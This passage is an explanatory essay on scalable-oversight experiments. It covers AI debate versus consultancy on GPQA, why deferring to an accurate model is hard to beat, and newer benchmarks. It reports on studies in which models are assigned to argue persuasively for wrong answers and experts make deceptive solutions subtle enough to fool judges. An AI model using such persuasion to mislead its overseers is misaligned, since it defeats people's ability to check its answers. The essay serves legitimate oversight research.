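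The debate experiments used GPQA in two forms. In the hidden-text form, the debaters could read an expert's explanation of the correct answer, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. This resembles the QuALITY experiments, except that one debater has to defend a wrong answer with quotations from a text explaining the right one. In the closed form, debaters and judge saw only the question and the options, so any advantage had to come from the debaters' greater knowledge or skill, which is the kind of gap the NYU group built GPQA to study.

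Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, including both forms of GPQA. Kenton and colleagues caution that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the judge hears only the wrong side half the time. A harder test is whether debate beats a judge who answers alone. For the five closed tasks taken together, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
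|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges here, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro knew as much as the debaters. On the three tasks where the text was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but all of them did better still when they could read the text.

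These pooled results show little about GPQA in particular, because they also cover four other closed tasks: MMLU, school maths, logic puzzles and questions about common misconceptions. Kenton and colleagues chart each task separately but base their conclusions on the pooled figures. With only 128 questions, an accuracy of around 60% has a margin of error of eight or nine points either way, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect on GPQA alone.

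The debaters were also weak at GPQA. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 41.5% on the main set. If it guessed whenever it didn't know, it knew a share k of the answers, where

k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.415

which gives k ≈ 0.22. On nearly four-fifths of the questions, then, neither debater knew the answer, and no format could have passed on knowledge that neither had. Bowman's advice to wait for better models still applied. Another debate project, *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, lists an early attempt with GPQA among its negative results.

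Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose its own side, which is closer to how people use AI models. On closed tasks, the adviser chose the correct answer 84% of the time. In open consultancy, the judges mostly accepted its choice even when it was wrong. When a second debater had to argue for the other answer, the judges caught many more of the errors but also rejected more of the correct answers.

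Human judges might do better or worse than these models, but no published study appears to have tested them with debate or consultancy on GPQA. The closest is *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which had people answer 88 Diamond questions. Individuals scored 38.3%, their majority vote scored 44.3%, and GPT-5-mini scored 68.2%. The study then tried two ways of combining people with the model. One showed people AI-generated guidance before they answered, and the other split a question into smaller problems and gave people the ones on which the model had low confidence. Neither used an adviser assigned to defend a wrong answer.

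### Why deference is hard to beat

Saturation makes GPQA much less useful for testing whether people can correct a model that answers as well as it can. No experiment has measured this loss, but a simple calculation gives a rough idea of its size.

Suppose a model picks one of two options and is right with probability a. A judge rejects a share c of its wrong answers and a share r of its right ones. With two options, rejecting one means choosing the other, so the judge's accuracy is

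a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

A judge who always defers to the model has c = r = 0 and scores a. Oversight improves on this only if (1 − a)c is larger than ar.

If a model is right 70% of the time, a judge who catches half of its errors can gain up to 15 percentage points, and still has a net gain after wrongly rejecting as many as 21% of the correct answers. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same judge can gain at most 2.5 points, and wrongly rejecting 3% of the correct answers is enough to cancel that gain.

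A model that scores 95% on Diamond has about ten answers marked wrong. Catching half of them changes five answers, too few for a statistically significant result on a single pass. Some of the ten are probably faults in the answer key, and a judge who correctly sides with the model on those is marked wrong too.

People can easily do worse than they would by accepting a model's answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. When asked directly beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after questioning the model, below the 75% they would have scored by copying its original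 answers.

The results also give rough estimates of c and r. Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly (c ≈ 0.38). To score 71% overall, participants must have rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. At those rates, they would score only 80% with a model that is right 95% of the time, 15 points less than if they always deferred to it. People would presumably trust a better model more, which would reduce this loss but also make them miss more of its errors.

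Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, which is encouraging for debate, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 experiments in which people with a chat model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the gain may therefore have come from participants using their own answer when they knew it and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

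Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that accuracy is the wrong measure for this reason. A judge who believes whatever a truthful model says would beat most oversight protocols while providing no oversight. They propose comparing how far the judge believes an adviser who argues for the true answer and one who argues for the false answer:

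score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing the case for it, and the false answer 0.6 after hearing the case for that, the difference in log probability is about 0.29. A judge who believes every adviser completely scores zero, however accurate the model usually is. In a small trial on school maths problems, debate did better on this measure than every other protocol tested, and consultancy did worse than a judge with no adviser.

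### Could researchers still use GPQA?

This measure suggests a way around GPQA's saturation, because researchers can tell a model which answer to defend. If a coin flip decides whether the model defends the correct answer or an incorrect one, a judge who always defers to it scores 50%, and every sound question becomes useful again. Today's models also fix the main weakness of the 2024 debates, since the debater assigned the correct answer will nearly always know why it is correct.

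Researchers could also choose a weaker adviser. A model at GPT-5-mini's level would get about 63 of the 198 Diamond questions wrong, which leaves plenty of errors to catch. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) defend saturated datasets on similar grounds in *FindTheFlaws*, since a weak judge can still supervise a model of moderate ability. They add that results on saturated datasets are less likely to carry over to future models than results on unsaturated ones, which is the main drawback of using an old model on an old benchmark.

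However, assigning answers brings back the problem of the NYU pilots. The model defending the wrong answer has to be persuasive, but companies train their models to be honest. Kenton and colleagues warn that this training may have weakened their dishonest debaters, and suggest repeating the work with models trained only to be helpful. In early tests for the coding pilots, the honest and dishonest models also differed visibly in style or formatting, so a judge could learn to identify the dishonest model without understanding the argument.

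*FindTheFlaws* deals with part of this problem by having experts edit the deceptive arguments. One of its five datasets, GPQA Diamond Plus, reuses 191 of the 198 Diamond questions. For each, GPT-4 Turbo drafted a step-by-step argument for a wrong answer. Specialists, most with PhDs, then tried to make the mistakes subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. They changed 165 of the 198 drafts. In 19 cases the team altered the answer options, most often because the experts could not build a good enough deceptive argument with the existing ones.

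The researchers then showed five language models the correct and the deceptive solutions, one at a time, and asked whether each was sound. Llama 3.3 70B was right 61% of the time and o3-mini 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models too often rejected solutions. For example, o3-mini rejected 96% of the deceptive solutions but also 45% of the correct ones. GPT-4o rejected about 75% of the deceptive solutions but located the first mistake in only 41% of them, so many of its correct rejections were probably made for the wrong reason.

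These solutions are well suited to an oversight experiment, but Recchia and colleagues did not measure how often the solutions fool people. The solutions are also fixed texts, so they can't answer a judge's questions or respond to an opponent, as a debater must.

Finding judges who don't know the answers has become harder too. People still know few of them, as the 38.3% score suggests, but chatbots on the web can now answer nearly all the questions. A new experiment would have to ban those chatbots and copies of the answer key, which would bring back the kind of artificial restriction that GPQA had removed. Model judges don't need a ban on browsing, but any trained since late 2023 may have had the questions in their training data.

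Ordinary web searches may not protect judges much either. In the second experiment of *Confirmation bias*, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Researchers can therefore still use GPQA for debates with assigned answers if they have a persuasive dishonest debater and control what the judges look up. It is a poor choice for testing whether people can correct the best current models when those models answer honestly.

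### Newer tasks

Some researchers have moved to problems whose answers a computer can check. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found most candidate benchmarks "either saturated or noisily labeled", so they used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 95.5% on GPQA Diamond but solved only 62.5% of the puzzles, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

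One model proposed an answer, and a critic (another copy of the same model) could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The baseline, open consultancy, used the same proposer without a critic. This setup doesn't require telling a model to lie, because the proposer makes enough real mistakes on hard problems.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's score for identifying correct answers and its score for identifying wrong ones. This stops a judge from scoring well by always trusting the proposer. If the proposer is right 95% of the time, such a judge would have 95% accuracy but a macro-F1 of about 49%, because it never identifies a wrong answer.

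Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and had no significant effect in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the successful pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more correct ones. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no measurable difference.

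Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three that succeeded were also the most capable. But the condition would help explain the weak results on closed GPQA in 2024. If Gemini 1.5 Pro could answer only about a fifth of the questions without guessing, it could not have helped even a weak judge much.

Other experiments have kept human judges but changed the subject matter. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge claims about it. These judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, while language models given similar personas reached 78.5%.

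Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) come closer to GPQA's subject matter in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. The five experiments had 507 participants in total, about half of whom started with a false belief about the general topic.

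Among people who read a debate and then judged the statements it covered, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The improvement is evidence in favour of debate, but the final accuracy is low. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which gives a margin of about ten points either way, so 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group and had more room to improve.

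When Carro and colleagues combined a small group's answers after a debate and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not raise accuracy further.

The results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both judges already knew most of the answers before the debate, so they had little to learn from the debaters, even though the science questions were new and specialised.
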